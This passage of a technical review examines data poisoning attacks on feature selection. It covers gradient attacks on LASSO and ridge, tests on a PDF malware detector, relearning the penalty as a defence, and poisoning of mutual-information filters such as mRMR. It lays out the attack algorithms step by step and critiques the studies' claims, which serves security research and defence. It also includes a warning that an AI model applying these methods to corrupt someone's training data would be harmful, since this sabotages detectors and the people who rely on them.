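S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the training points, μ contains the average value of each feature, and I is the identity matrix. Moving the point changes the model's output for it and makes its existing error count towards different features. The right-hand side of the first equation covers both effects. The term *v* is the rate at which *r* changes with the weights. Xiao and colleagues set it to I for ridge, (1 − ρ)I for the elastic net, and zero for LASSO.

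With the gradient in hand, the attack on *q* points runs as follows:

1. Train the model on the attacker's data together with all *q* points.
2. Compute the gradient of W for one of the points.
3. Add the gradient to the point, then move any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. The difference between the result and the current point is the direction *d*. A feature at 0.9 with a gradient of 0.4 would go to 1.3, which becomes 1, so its entry in *d* is 0.1.
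4. Try the full step along *d*, then shorter and shorter steps. Retrain each time, and accept the first step of size η for which W(new) ≥ W(old) + ση‖d‖², where σ is a small positive constant.
5. Do the same for the next point. After the last one, start again with the first, and stop when a whole round changes W by less than a small amount ε.

The inequality in the fourth step differs from the one Xiao and colleagues print, W(new) ≤ W(old) − ση‖d‖². Theirs is the test for minimising W and would weaken the attack with every step.

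Xiao and colleagues revisit every injected point because the best place for one depends on where the others are. The model hardly changes between steps, so the previous solution is a good starting point for retraining. An attacker could instead save time by adding the points one at a time and leaving the earlier ones fixed.

Like the attack on support vector machines, the method finds only a local maximum. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation to a bilevel problem of this kind, but for logistic regression rather than LASSO. An experiment that uses gradient ascent on LASSO therefore gives a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do, and a better search might find a more damaging attack.

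A keyword count has to be a whole number, so with a cap of 20 the permitted feature values are 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on. A step along the gradient will usually land between these values, so Xiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient only to find promising candidates. The attacker takes the features with the largest absolute gradients and changes one of them at a time in the direction that should raise W. She computes W for each version of the point, keeps the best, and repeats until no change raises W. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) instead builds the discrete choices into the bilevel problem as binary variables. On two public data sets, its heuristic for solving the problem produced stronger attacks on ridge regression than earlier methods did.

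### Features with zero weight

Xiao and colleagues set *v* to zero for LASSO, which assumes that *r* stays fixed when the injected point moves. That is correct for a selected feature, whose *r* remains +1 or −1 until its weight reaches zero. For an unselected feature, *r* usually changes while the weight stays at zero. In the nine-point example, *r* rises from 0.6 to 1 in steps of 0.05 over the first eight points, and the weight remains exactly zero.

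Without *v*, the left-hand side of the equations no longer contains the penalty strength and has the same form as in ordinary unpenalized regression, where every weight can respond to every change. The equations also have no unique solution if one of the 114 keywords never occurs in the training files, because nothing then determines how its weight would change.

*Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* (Lei, 2017) describes, for reasons unrelated to attacks, how the LASSO solution changes with the label of one added point. If the label equals the model's existing prediction for that point, the solution stays the same. As the label moves away from that value, the weights of the selected features change linearly. The unselected features keep a weight of zero, while their inner products with the residuals change linearly. A feature joins the selected set when its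 inner product reaches λ in absolute value and leaves when its weight reaches zero, and after either change the weights and inner products follow lines with new slopes.

Öllerer and colleagues reached a matching result for very small amounts of contamination, which leave every zero weight at zero but can have an unlimited effect on the weights of the selected features if the contaminating values are extreme. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020) also computes the derivative of a LASSO solution from the selected features alone, though it uses the derivative to tune the penalty strength. A feature exactly at the selection threshold has no single correct derivative, and *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (2021) gives a range of admissible ones.

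The correct derivative isn't necessarily a better guide for an attacker, though. It is zero for every unselected feature, even one whose product is 19.9 when it needs 20 to enter, so she can't tell from it that a slightly larger step would bring that feature in. The derivative that Xiao and colleagues use lets the weights of unselected features change before those features reach the threshold. This may lead the search towards new features or waste steps on features that are far from entering.

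The error can't inflate the measured damage, because the attack retrains the real LASSO at every step and accepts the step only if W has risen. A bad gradient may make the search stop too soon or lead it to a less harmful point. The results on PDF malware therefore don't depend on the assumption being right.

### Promoting and suppressing chosen features

An attacker with a particular feature in mind needs an objective other than W. *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) provides one. Its attacker sees the whole data set and, instead of injecting points, alters the existing responses (the numbers the model is meant to predict), the existing feature values, or both. One budget limits the total change to the responses, and another limits the total change to the features.

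She sorts the features into those she wants to suppress, those she wants to promote, and those that should stay as they are. She then minimises half the sum of these terms:

- sᵢ wᵢ² for each feature to suppress, with sᵢ > 0
- eᵢ wᵢ² for each feature to promote, with eᵢ < 0, so that a larger weight lowers the total
- μᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)² for each feature to leave alone, where wᵢ⁰ is its weight before the attack and μᵢ > 0

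The third group is meant to keep the attack from being noticed. If only two weights change and the rest of the model looks the same as last month, an operator has less reason to suspect anything.

Li and colleagues also needed to know how the weights respond to changes in the data, so they smoothed the kink. They replaced each absolute weight |wᵢ| in the penalty with a new variable uᵢ and required that wᵢ lie between −uᵢ and uᵢ. This leaves the solution unchanged, because minimising the penalty pushes every uᵢ down to |wᵢ|. They then used an interior-point method, which replaces the requirement with a barrier term, −(1/t) log(uᵢ² − wᵢ²), that grows without limit as wᵢ approaches either bound. For any finite *t* the problem is smooth, and as *t* increases its solution approaches that of LASSO.

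The response of the weights to the responses *y* then has a simple form:

∂w/∂y = (XᵀX + D)⁻¹ Xᵀ

D is a diagonal matrix with the entry 1/(t(uᵢ² + wᵢ²)) for feature *i*. Without D, this would be the formula for ordinary regression. With t = 1,000 and λ = 2, the value of λ in their first test, a feature with weight 0.5 has an entry of about 0.002, which is negligible. A feature with zero weight has a uᵢ of only 0.001, so its entry is 1,000. The corresponding entries of XᵀX in that test are around 30, so the 1,000 keeps the weight almost fixed. The formula therefore treats selected and unselected features differently without anyone having to sort them first. The equations of Xiao and colleagues don't do this for LASSO.

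It is still hard to start promoting an unselected feature. The term eᵢwᵢ² is flat at zero, so the gradient for a feature with no weight is almost zero, and D shrinks it further. A small gradient remains because the barrier leaves most weights slightly off zero. The attacker follows this gradient in small steps and brings the altered data back within the budgets after each step.

The first test used artificial data with 30 rows and 50 features, ten of which influenced the response. Li and colleagues randomly picked one feature to promote and another to suppress, and altered only the responses. The attack moved both weights as intended and left the others almost unchanged. However, the alteration could be sizable, with a Euclidean norm of up to 5, compared with about 17 for the original responses in data generated this way.

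They also compared altering the responses with altering the features, this time capping the sum of the absolute changes at 5. The attacker tries to minimize her objective. Altering the responses brought it to 0.0095, altering the features to −0.0969, and altering both, with a budget of 5 for each, to −0.2291. Altering the features therefore helped her more here than altering the responses.

Three further tests used more realistic problems, two of them with real data:

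| Task | What the attacker changed | Effect on the selection | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octane rating of gasoline from light absorption at 401 wavelengths, 60 samples | Responses and features | Suppressed two important wavelengths and promoted two that had zero weight | R² on test data fell from 0.979 to 0.694 |
| Direction of four simulated signal sources, 30 sensors | Responses only | Hid one source and created a false one | Not measured separately |
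| Temperature in Brazil from six weather variables at 403 places in the ocean | Responses and features | Suppressed a place near the Brazilian coast and promoted another | R² on test data fell from 0.55 to 0.37 |

R² is the share of the variation in the response that the model predicts. The second and third tasks used variants of LASSO that keep or drop features in groups, such as all six variables for one place. The method needed only small changes to handle these variants.

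In the signal test, Li and colleagues thought the attack would be hard to detect because the altered measurements looked as if they contained ordinary noise. But the attacker could change each measurement by up to 1.5, which is 15 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.1. The weather test is more convincing evidence that the attack would be hard to detect. There the attacker could change each value by at most 0.2, which is about a quarter of the temperatures' standard deviation, judging by the reported errors. With 720 months of training data, the attacker's changes moved the apparent cause of Brazil's temperature from the nearby ocean to a different place.

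The octane result is based on only 12 test samples. In all the tests, the attacker knew the complete data set and the penalty strength. Li and colleagues left defences for later work.

### Changing every row a little

The entry condition explains why an attacker who can alter every row needs only small changes. In the example with 300 points, she had to raise the product from 12 to more than 20, and nine injected points did it by adding 1 each. Suppose she can change the responses instead, and the squares of the feature's values again add up to 100. If she changes each response by 0.081 times the feature's value in that row, the product rises by 0.081 × 100 = 8.1, to 20.1, and the feature enters the model. The typical change is then less than 0.05, for responses of size 1.

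No single row stands out after such an attack, so a defender looking for unusual points would find little. The nine injected points are easy to spot because they are identical, with one feature at its maximum and the rest at zero. An attacker could vary them, but each would still need a large residual to have much effect on the product.

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, measured how much harm small changes to all responses can do to an elastic net with 50 features and 100 training points. Like Li and colleagues, they smooth the kink, but they gradually remove the smoothing and combine gradients from several nearby data sets, which helps where the slope changes abruptly. Their optimised attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to about 17, while the best of 2,000 random alterations with the same budget raised it to only 11.3.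 On test data the attacker had not used, the error after the optimised attack was about 13.

In Solla and Royset's attack, a typical change was about 17% of the size of a typical response. They describe the alteration as 3% of the magnitude of the responses, but their budget limits the sum of squares. They tested the attack on artificial data in five runs and did not report which features the model selected.

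Altering every row requires much more access than injecting a few new ones. The attacker has to be able to write to the stored data or control all the sensors that produce it, whereas anyone who can upload a file can inject a point. Making small changes to the responses also requires responses that can take any value. A PDF detector's labels are +1 and −1, so a label of 1.05 would immediately reveal the attack. The attacker could still make small changes to the feature values, but for keyword counts that would mean editing files other people submitted. Injection is therefore the more realistic threat for a detector trained on uploads. Small changes to every row are a greater concern when measurements pass through a system the attacker has already broken into.

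## Testing the LASSO attack on PDF malware detection

Xiao and colleagues tested their attack on a detector of malicious PDF files. They took 5,993 malicious files from Contagio, a blog that publishes malware samples for researchers, and collected 5,951 harmless files from the web. The detector only counts keywords and ignores the scripts, Flash objects or programs that the keywords refer to. They extracted 114 keywords as features from the first 1,000 files in chronological order, and capped each count at 20. They then drew 300 training files and 5,000 test files at random from the other 10,944, and did this five times and averaged the results.

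On each training set they fitted LASSO, ridge regression and an elastic net with ρ = 0.5, and used each method both to rank the features and to classify the files. The attacker with perfect knowledge used the 300 training files to calculate where to place her points, while the attacker with limited knowledge used 300 other files from the same collection. Both used the gradient method and injected up to 75 points, or 20% of the resulting training set.

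For comparison, Xiao and colleagues ran a much simpler attack that copied random training files and gave the copies the opposite label. It shows how much harm wrong labels do without optimised features.

### Errors and selected features

LASSO misclassified about 2% of the 5,000 test files without poison and about 20% with 75 injected points. Error rose slightly less for ridge and the elastic net. The copies with flipped labels did much less harm, so the attacker gained a lot by optimising the features of her points.

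Xiao and colleagues considered the effect on the selected features more significant than the effect on the error. They compared the top 30 and top 50 features before and after poisoning. The stability index fell quickly towards zero, especially for LASSO and the elastic net, while ridge was more stable. LASSO's selection became almost random at a poisoning fraction below 5%, or at most 15 points injected among 300 clean files.

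The attack worked about as well with surrogate data as with the real training data, but in this experiment both came from the same pool of files. An outsider who collects files with her own honeypots may not get data that matches the training set so closely.

Xiao and colleagues concluded from the fall in the index that the attacker "can almost arbitrarily control feature selection", which goes further than their evidence. The attacker in this experiment was trying to increase the loss and the penalty, not to get particular features selected, so an index near zero doesn't show that she could choose them. Making the detector drop a specific feature, such as the JavaScript keyword, is a different and possibly harder task.

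The index is also hard to interpret if LASSO keeps fewer than 30 features, because some of the top 30 then have a weight of zero and are tied. Suppose LASSO keeps the same 20 features with and without poison, and the last ten places in each list are filled at random from the other 94. The two lists share about 21 features, and the index is about 0.6 even though the selection hasn't changed. If LASSO keeps only five features, the index falls to about 0.13. Software that always lists tied features in the same order would instead make the lists look more alike than they are.

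### Bias and variance

These results seem to contradict LASSO's reputation for robustness. Xiao and colleagues explain the conflict by dividing prediction error into variance and bias. Variance is how much a method's predictions change when it is trained on different samples of files, and bias is how far the average of those predictions is from the right answer. Ordinary noise mainly adds variance, which LASSO is good at reducing, whereas poisoning adds to the bias that LASSO already introduces.

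LASSO's entry condition shows why poisoned points affect feature selection more than the same number of random errors. In the earlier example, a feature's product with the residuals was 8 short of the threshold, and the attacker got the feature selected with nine points because each one added 1. Random errors that add or subtract 1 with equal probability mostly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with the square root of their number. It takes about 64 of them to produce a typical shift of 8, and half the time the shift is away from the threshold.

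This explanation is plausible, but Xiao and colleagues did not test it and left the effect of poisoning on bias and variance for future work. It also doesn't account for ridge's better performance, since ridge also accepts more bias in return for lower variance. They suggest that ridge does better because it uses more features and spreads the weights more evenly, so each training point has less influence on the ranking. As further support, they cite a 2014 study by Li and Vorobeychik in which the absolute-weight penalty made evasion easier. But an evasion attack doesn't change the training data, so that study can't show how poisoning affects feature selection.

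### Limits of the design

This experiment doesn't show whether an operator should use feature selection at all. Testing that would require training the same classifier on all 114 keywords and on a selected subset, then poisoning both, as later studies did. Comparing LASSO with ridge doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because they differ in their penalties as well as in the number of features they use. Still, ridge gives some weight to nearly every feature, and its error rose almost as much as LASSO's, which suggests that most of the damage would have occurred without selection.

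A low index also does not show that the new selection was worse. The keywords /JavaScript and /JS, for example, usually occur together in a PDF, because one declares a script and the other introduces its text. In an extreme case, a detector could have 30 such pairs and use one keyword from each. An attack that made it switch to the other keyword in every pair would lower the index from 1 to −0.36 without causing any extra errors.

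The results on PDF files are consistent with some replacement of this kind but don't prove it. Feature selection became almost random with at most 15 injected points, but the error did not increase tenfold until 75 had been injected. Xiao and colleagues don't report a test that separates the two effects. One could train a new classifier on clean data using only the features selected under attack. Any increase in error would then come from the selection, because the weights would be learned without the poisoned points.

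The training sets were small, with fewer than three files per feature. With more data, chance would have less influence on which keywords LASSO selects, and an attacker would have to inject more files. For a detector trained on 30,000 files, a poisoning fraction just under 5% would take 1,500 injected files. Xiao and colleagues suggested studying how the damage depends on the ratio of training examples to features. The five runs are also less independent than they appear, because their test sets of 5,000 files each were drawn from only 10,944 files and must have overlapped.

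The draws also mixed older and newer files at random, whereas an operator trains on past files to recognise future ones. The injected points were lists of 114 keyword counts, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe building PDF files with those counts or checking that antivirus software would give the files the labels the attacker needed. They also didn't try to remove the injected points before training, and points of this kind can be easy to detect.

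How well the result carries over to other data is uncertain, because linear classifiers vary enormously in how easily an attacker can poison them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran several of the strongest known attacks on seven classification tasks, with one poisoned point for every 33 clean ones (a ratio of 3%). They criticised some earlier evaluations for using very small data sets. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any given task, but the damage differed greatly between tasks. These are the largest increases for a support vector machine on five of the tasks:

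| Task | Error without poison | Increase in percentage points | Reach of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 4 |
| High or low income, from census data | 21.5% | 3.2 | 3 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 7 |
| Photo of a dog or a fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 20 |
| Spam or legitimate email (Enron) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 100 |

The last column helps explain the differences. It divides the range of outputs that permitted points can produce in the clean model by the distance between the two classes' average outputs. If the range is large, a few extreme points can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suya and colleagues also found more damage where the two classes overlapped more. They showed only that these properties correlate with vulnerability, but they proved how the properties limit the best possible attack in a simplified case with one feature. A low error on clean data did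 not guarantee safety. When they removed the emails closest to the boundary from the Enron data, the clean error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised the error by 33.1 points.

Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises the error by more percentage points than the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, expressed as a percentage. The strongest attack on the PDF detector added 75 poisoned samples to 300 clean ones, a ratio of 25%, and raised LASSO's error by about 18 percentage points, so it fails that test. A tenfold increase in missed malware and false alarms is still serious for a security product, and they note that the increase relative to the original error may matter more in such cases.

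### The objection to a fixed penalty

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that the PDF experiment exaggerates the damage because it keeps λ constant however much poison the attacker injects. An operator whose detector suddenly made ten times as many mistakes would probably adjust it. A higher λ penalizes the model more for giving weight to the patterns the attacker plants, so retuning λ could undo part of the attack.

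This may not be what Xiao and colleagues did. They write that they optimised λ by "retaining the best value over the entire regularization path", the series of solutions obtained by varying λ from high to low. They don't state which data they used to judge the best value, or whether they chose again after each injection. The attack does treat λ as constant, since its gradient has no term for a change in λ. *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop paper that raised the same objection, represented the older method with one λ chosen on clean data, and called this only "similar to" the original settings.

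In the new formulation, the operator has a small trusted validation set, and both sides care about the loss *L* on it:

min over λ, max over D_p of L(D_val, w*)

D_p is the set of poisoned points, and D_val is the trusted validation set. The classifier learns the weights w* from the clean and poisoned training data at penalty strength λ. The attacker moves her points to increase the loss on the trusted set, and the operator changes λ to reduce that loss. The attacker knows everything about the system, including the trusted examples, but she can't alter them.

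In a literal reading of the formula, the operator commits to a λ before the attacker responds. An operator who tunes λ after the poison has arrived does at least as well. In practice, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues changed λ and the poison together. They copied 350 random training images, gave the copies the opposite label, and replaced 350 clean images with them. In each round they trained the classifier for a fixed number of steps, then worked backwards through those steps to calculate how the validation loss depended on λ and on every pixel of the poisoned images. They then moved the pixels a little in the direction that raised the loss, and λ in the direction that lowered it. After 120 to 150 rounds they froze the batch and started on the next one.

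Like the search by Xiao and colleagues, this one can miss the most damaging attack.

A toy example with two features and 32 training points shows why the choice of λ, the penalty strength, matters. A single poisoned point shifted the boundary of an unpenalised classifier a long way, but hardly moved it when the classifier had a squared-weight penalty with λ = 20. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues then calculated the best λ for each possible position of the poisoned point, and found that it was highest where the point could do the most harm.

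The main experiments used logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates the probability of each class, on three pairs of image classes:

| Images | Features | Training | Trusted validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 or 8 (MNIST) | 784 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Trousers or pullover (Fashion-MNIST) | 784 | 5,000 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Airplane or frog (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

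Carnerero-Cano and colleagues poisoned up to 1,750 images, or 35% of the training set, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They tested ridge's squared-weight penalty and LASSO's absolute-weight penalty. For each, they compared four ways of setting its strength: no penalty, a very high one, the best one for clean data, and one relearned on the trusted set as the poison increased.

The attack was very effective against the classifiers with no penalty or with the λ chosen on clean data. A very high penalty kept the error from rising much under attack but made it higher when there was no attack, especially on CIFAR-10. When λ was relearned, the error was about as low on clean data as without a penalty, rose only moderately as the poison increased, and came close to that of the very high penalty when there was a lot of poison. The learned λ rose with the poisoning fraction and then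 levelled off. Both penalties reduced the damage by a similar amount.

Relearning λ helped small neural networks with two hidden layers even more than it helped logistic regression. The attacker can bend the decision boundary of such a network in more ways, so a penalty can prevent more distortion.

Raising λ made the attack less damaging, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the bias explanation. A higher λ increases bias and, with LASSO's penalty, generally leaves fewer features, so if accepting more bias made a method more vulnerable, the attack should have become more damaging. The damage probably fell because a strong penalty prevents the weights from moving far in any direction, including the attacker's. But a strong penalty also raises the error before any attack, so a detector with a very high λ may still be poor even though the attack damages it less.

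### Whether relearning the penalty protects the selection

The objection is weaker against the finding about selected features. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also calculated the stability index for the top 20, 40 and 80 pixels on MNIST and for up to 800 on CIFAR-10. With either penalty, it fell as the poisoning fraction rose in every case they tested. The selection was least stable without a penalty and generally most stable with a very high one. Stability with the relearned λ was usually in between, because the operator had chosen λ to reduce the error, which can make the selection less stable. At high strength, the squared-weight penalty kept the selection more stable than the absolute-weight penalty did, which agrees with ridge's better result on PDF files.

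The entry condition implies that raising λ makes it harder for an attacker to plant a feature but can also remove a useful one. In the example with 300 clean points, the attacker needed nine injected points to get her feature selected at λ = 20, and she needs 19 at λ = 30. But a useful feature whose product would be 25 if its weight were zero has a small weight at λ = 20 and drops out at λ = 30.

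Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not repeat the PDF experiment, so we can't tell from their results how much of the increase from 2% to 20% a better λ would have prevented. They used many more training examples, and they used logistic regression, which limits the influence of a badly misclassified point, whereas under LASSO's squared loss that influence keeps growing with the error. They also trained by gradient descent, which usually leaves unimportant weights near zero instead of exactly at zero. Their stability results therefore concern a ranking of pixels and are only indirect evidence about which features LASSO keeps.

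Their method of calculating gradients also assumes a smooth loss, but the absolute-weight penalty isn't smooth. As in the LASSO attack by Xiao and colleagues, the penalty drops out of the part of the calculation that tracks how the weights respond. This may have weakened the attack on the absolute-weight penalty, which would make relearning λ look more effective than it is.

### The need for clean validation data

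An operator without trusted examples can't expect the same benefit. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note this limit, and *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning* (Carnerero Cano, 2024) states the same condition. Operators usually choose λ by cross-validation, which splits the training data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. Any poison in the training data therefore ends up in the validation parts too.

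Suppose that 20 of 100 validation files are poisoned. With a high λ, the poison has little effect on the detector, which misclassifies only 4 of the 80 clean files. But its predictions differ from the false labels on all 20 poisoned files, so its measured error is 24%. With a low λ, the detector fits the poisoned data. It misclassifies 16 clean files but matches all 20 false labels, so its measured error is 16%. Cross-validation would choose the low λ, even though that detector makes four times as many mistakes on clean files.

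In the experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the validation set was completely clean, so they don't show how much poison it could contain before relearning λ stopped helping. Other defences that use trusted data can fail quickly. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, put small numbers of poisoned images into the trusted sets of five defences:

| Defence and what it does | Poisoned images in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | With poison |
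|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD, recognises models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Detection score (guessing gives 50) | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Success rate of the backdoor | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Success rate of the backdoor | 12.58% | 81.82% |
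| MW-Net, trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

None of the five tunes a penalty. The closest is MW-Net, which uses the trusted set to learn a weight for each training example. Even with wrong labels on a fifth of its trusted images, it did better than training without a defence (69.99%). Tuning λ may also degrade gradually, because the operator sets a single number from the average loss over hundreds of examples, which one bad example changes only a little. That is a guess from how the method works, and Zeng and colleagues did not test it.

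Checking the trusted examples by hand is not a complete solution either. In a study by Zeng and colleagues, people who inspected images were good at spotting wrong labels but missed many poisoned images. They did hardly better than chance when the attacker had altered only the images and left the labels correct. Zeng and colleagues' program, Meta-Sift, searches for a clean subset by splitting the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. Against a wide range of attacks on image data, it picked subsets with no poisoned examples. An operator could use such a subset to tune λ if the poison in her own data also differs enough from the clean examples for Meta-Sift to separate them.

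The trusted set doesn't have to be large. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues varied its size and relearned λ, smaller sets gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, while larger sets did better on CIFAR-10. A larger set helps the operator choose λ but also helps an attacker who knows its contents, because poison designed on more examples works better on new data.

Their smallest standard set still had 500 images, a tenth of the training data. The same proportion for the PDF detector would be 30 files, on which a detector with a 2% error rate would make less than one mistake on average and one with a 20% error rate would make six. Thirty files would therefore be enough to notice the full attack, but would help little in choosing among several reasonable values of λ. The operator would also have to keep replacing the files as malware changes, and new malware reaches her through the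 same honeypots and upload sites that the attacker uses.

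## Poisoning filters that rank features by mutual information

Unlike LASSO, a filter fits no model, so it has no loss for an attacker to raise. The operator can use any classifier on the features the filter keeps. Many filters score each feature by its mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about the label. The score depends on how often each value occurs with each label, so an attacker can change it by adding rows to the training data.

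### Scores from a table of counts

Mutual information builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p(y) is the share of training rows with label *y*, the entropy of the label is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

This is 1 bit if half of the files are malicious, about 0.47 bits if 10% are, and zero if all files have the same label. The same formula gives the entropy H(F) of a feature, and the joint entropy H(F,Y) when p is the share of each combination of feature value and label. The mutual information is

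I(F;Y) = H(F) + H(Y) − H(F,Y)

Mutual information is zero if the feature and the label are unrelated. Unlike ordinary correlation, it picks up relationships that don't follow a straight line.

Suppose a filter checks only whether each of two keywords, A and B, occurs in a PDF file, and has 100 training files:

| | With A | Without A | With B | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
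| Harmless | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

Each keyword occurs in half the files and half the files are malicious, so H(F) and H(Y) are both 1. For A, the four combinations have shares of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which gives a joint entropy of 1.722. The mutual information is therefore 2 − 1.722 = 0.278 bits. The same calculation for B gives only 0.029 bits.

An attacker who wants B to outrank A can add malicious files that contain B but not A, and an equal number of harmless files that contain A but not B:

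| Rows added | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.278 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.155 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 22 | 0.071 | 0.087 |

Before poisoning, A points to the right label in 80 of the 100 files and B in 60. Each added row is a success for B and a failure for A, so 20 rows close the gap and 22 reverse the order, at a poisoning fraction of 18%. With 10,000 clean files in the same proportions, the attacker would need just over 2,000 rows. If A had been right in only 62 of the 100 files, four rows would have been enough. An attacker therefore needs many more rows to displace a much better feature than to swap two with similar scores.

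For features with many possible values, such as keyword counts, filters usually sort the values into bins first. This limits a single row's influence, because a file that repeats a keyword a thousand times still adds only 1 to the count of the highest bin. But if the operator recalculates equal-width bins from the smallest and largest values in each new training set, one enormous value can push all the genuine ones into the lowest bin and reduce the feature's score to almost zero.

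### Why the first choice matters

The simplest of these filters, mutual information maximisation (MIM), keeps the *k* features with the highest scores. It ignores redundancy, so it may keep two keywords that nearly always occur together. Most later rules therefore use greedy forward selection, but evaluate candidates with a score instead of a trained model. They start with the feature that has the most mutual information with the label, then repeatedly add the candidate that scores best given the features already selected.

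One of the best-known rules is minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR). If S is the set of features selected so far and |S| is their number, the score of a candidate Fᵢ is

I(Fᵢ;Y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(Fᵢ;Fⱼ)

where the sum runs over the features Fⱼ in S. The first term is the candidate's relevance to the label, and the second is its average redundancy with the features already selected. An older rule, mutual information feature selection (MIFS), multiplies the sum by a fixed number instead of dividing it by |S|.

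With such a rule, a wrong first choice can change the second without any further effort from the attacker. Suppose that A or B is already in, and that keywords C and D are the next candidates:

| Candidate | Relevance | Shared with A | Shared with B | Score if A came first | Score if B came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.09 |

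mRMR picks C after A but D after B, although the relevance of C and D is the same in both cases. The third choice then depends on both earlier ones. MIM scores every feature separately, so its earlier choices don't affect later ones.

Joint mutual information (JMI) scores a candidate feature by adding up, over the features already selected, how much the candidate and each selected feature together reveal about the label. It can therefore recognise a feature that is useful only in combination with one already selected. In *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) brought almost two decades of mutual-information rules under one statistical interpretation. They concluded that JMI offered the best tradeoff of accuracy, stability and flexibility for small samples. They compared the rules on ordinary data and did not consider an attacker.

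### Replacing the best feature

*Data Poisoning Attacks against MRMR* (Liu and Ditzler, 2019) presented the first attack on a filter that ranks features by mutual information. The attack uses a greedy heuristic to make mRMR select features it would not normally select. *Data poisoning against information-theoretic feature selection* (Liu and Ditzler, 2021) replaced the heuristic with an optimisation problem and targeted the choice of the first feature, a step that all greedy rules of this type share.

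The attacker identifies the feature F* that has the most mutual information with the label in the clean data. She then chooses another feature F as the false best and proceeds as follows:

1. List the permitted combinations of a value of F, a value of F* and a label. Each value must occur in the clean data, and at least one of the two values must have occurred with that label.
2. Start with a budget of one row. Work out how many rows of each combination to add so that I(F;Y) − I(F*;Y) becomes as large as possible.
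3. If the difference is still not above zero, increase the budget by one row and solve the problem again, up to a fixed limit.
4. Once F outranks F*, fill in the other columns of each new row from a randomly drawn real row.

The entropy of the label cancels out of the difference in the second step, which leaves

H(F) − H(F,Y) − H(F*) + H(F*,Y)

The attacker treats the row counts as continuous, solves for them with an interior-point method, and rounds the result. The example with A and B has eight possible combinations, and the attack shown there uses two of them. A simpler version raises or lowers the score of a single feature by a chosen amount, which would suit an attacker who only wants to suppress one keyword.

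Liu and Ditzler's stopping rule compares only two features, so it doesn't guarantee that the filter will then select the false best feature first, although they write that it will. Suppose a third keyword was right in 75 of the 100 files, for a score of 0.189. The attacker fills its column in the added rows with values from random real rows, so 22 added rows reduce its score only to about 0.125. B has just overtaken A with a score of 0.087, but the third keyword ranks first. The attacker has removed A from the top, but she would need to add more rows to put B there.

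The attacker also needs considerable access. She sees the clean training data, from which she computes all the counts, and she sets the labels of the rows she adds. Liu and Ditzler nevertheless call their setting "limited knowledge". She doesn't need to know which greedy rule the operator uses or which classifier comes afterwards.

### Results on 16 data sets

Liu and Ditzler tested the attack on 16 public data sets with 13 to 2,000 features and 32 to 4,827 training rows. The values had already been sorted into fixed-width bins, so the attack could not move the bin edges. Seven greedy rules, including mRMR, MIFS and JMI, each selected 15% of the features. Liu and Ditzler tried every feature except the true best as the false best, but if there were more than 500 of these, they tried only the 500 highest-scoring ones. The attacker could add at most as many rows as the clean data contained.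 On three data sets, the attack failed for some false bests even with that many added rows.

To measure the effect on errors, they took the false best that had changed the selection most, according to Kuncheva's stability index. They then tested two classifiers on clean data. One was a decision tree. The other, a nearest-neighbour classifier, labels a new row by a vote among the five most similar training rows. With JMI as the selection rule, the results on eight of the data sets were:

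| Data set | Clean rows | Added rows | Poisoning fraction | Nearest-neighbour error | Tree error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine (chemical measurements) | 134 | 58 | 30.2% | 0.092 → 0.233 | 0.098 → 0.258 |
| pengcolon (gene activity) | 47 | 40 | 46.0% | 0.164 → 0.282 | 0.171 → 0.258 |
| splice (DNA sequences) | 2,382 | 1,873 | 44.0% | 0.106 → 0.155 | 0.051 → 0.169 |
| congress (votes) | 435 | 130 | 23.0% | 0.046 → 0.069 | 0.039 → 0.078 |
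| krvskp (chess endgames) | 2,397 | 1,045 | 30.4% | 0.070 → 0.080 | 0.061 → 0.117 |
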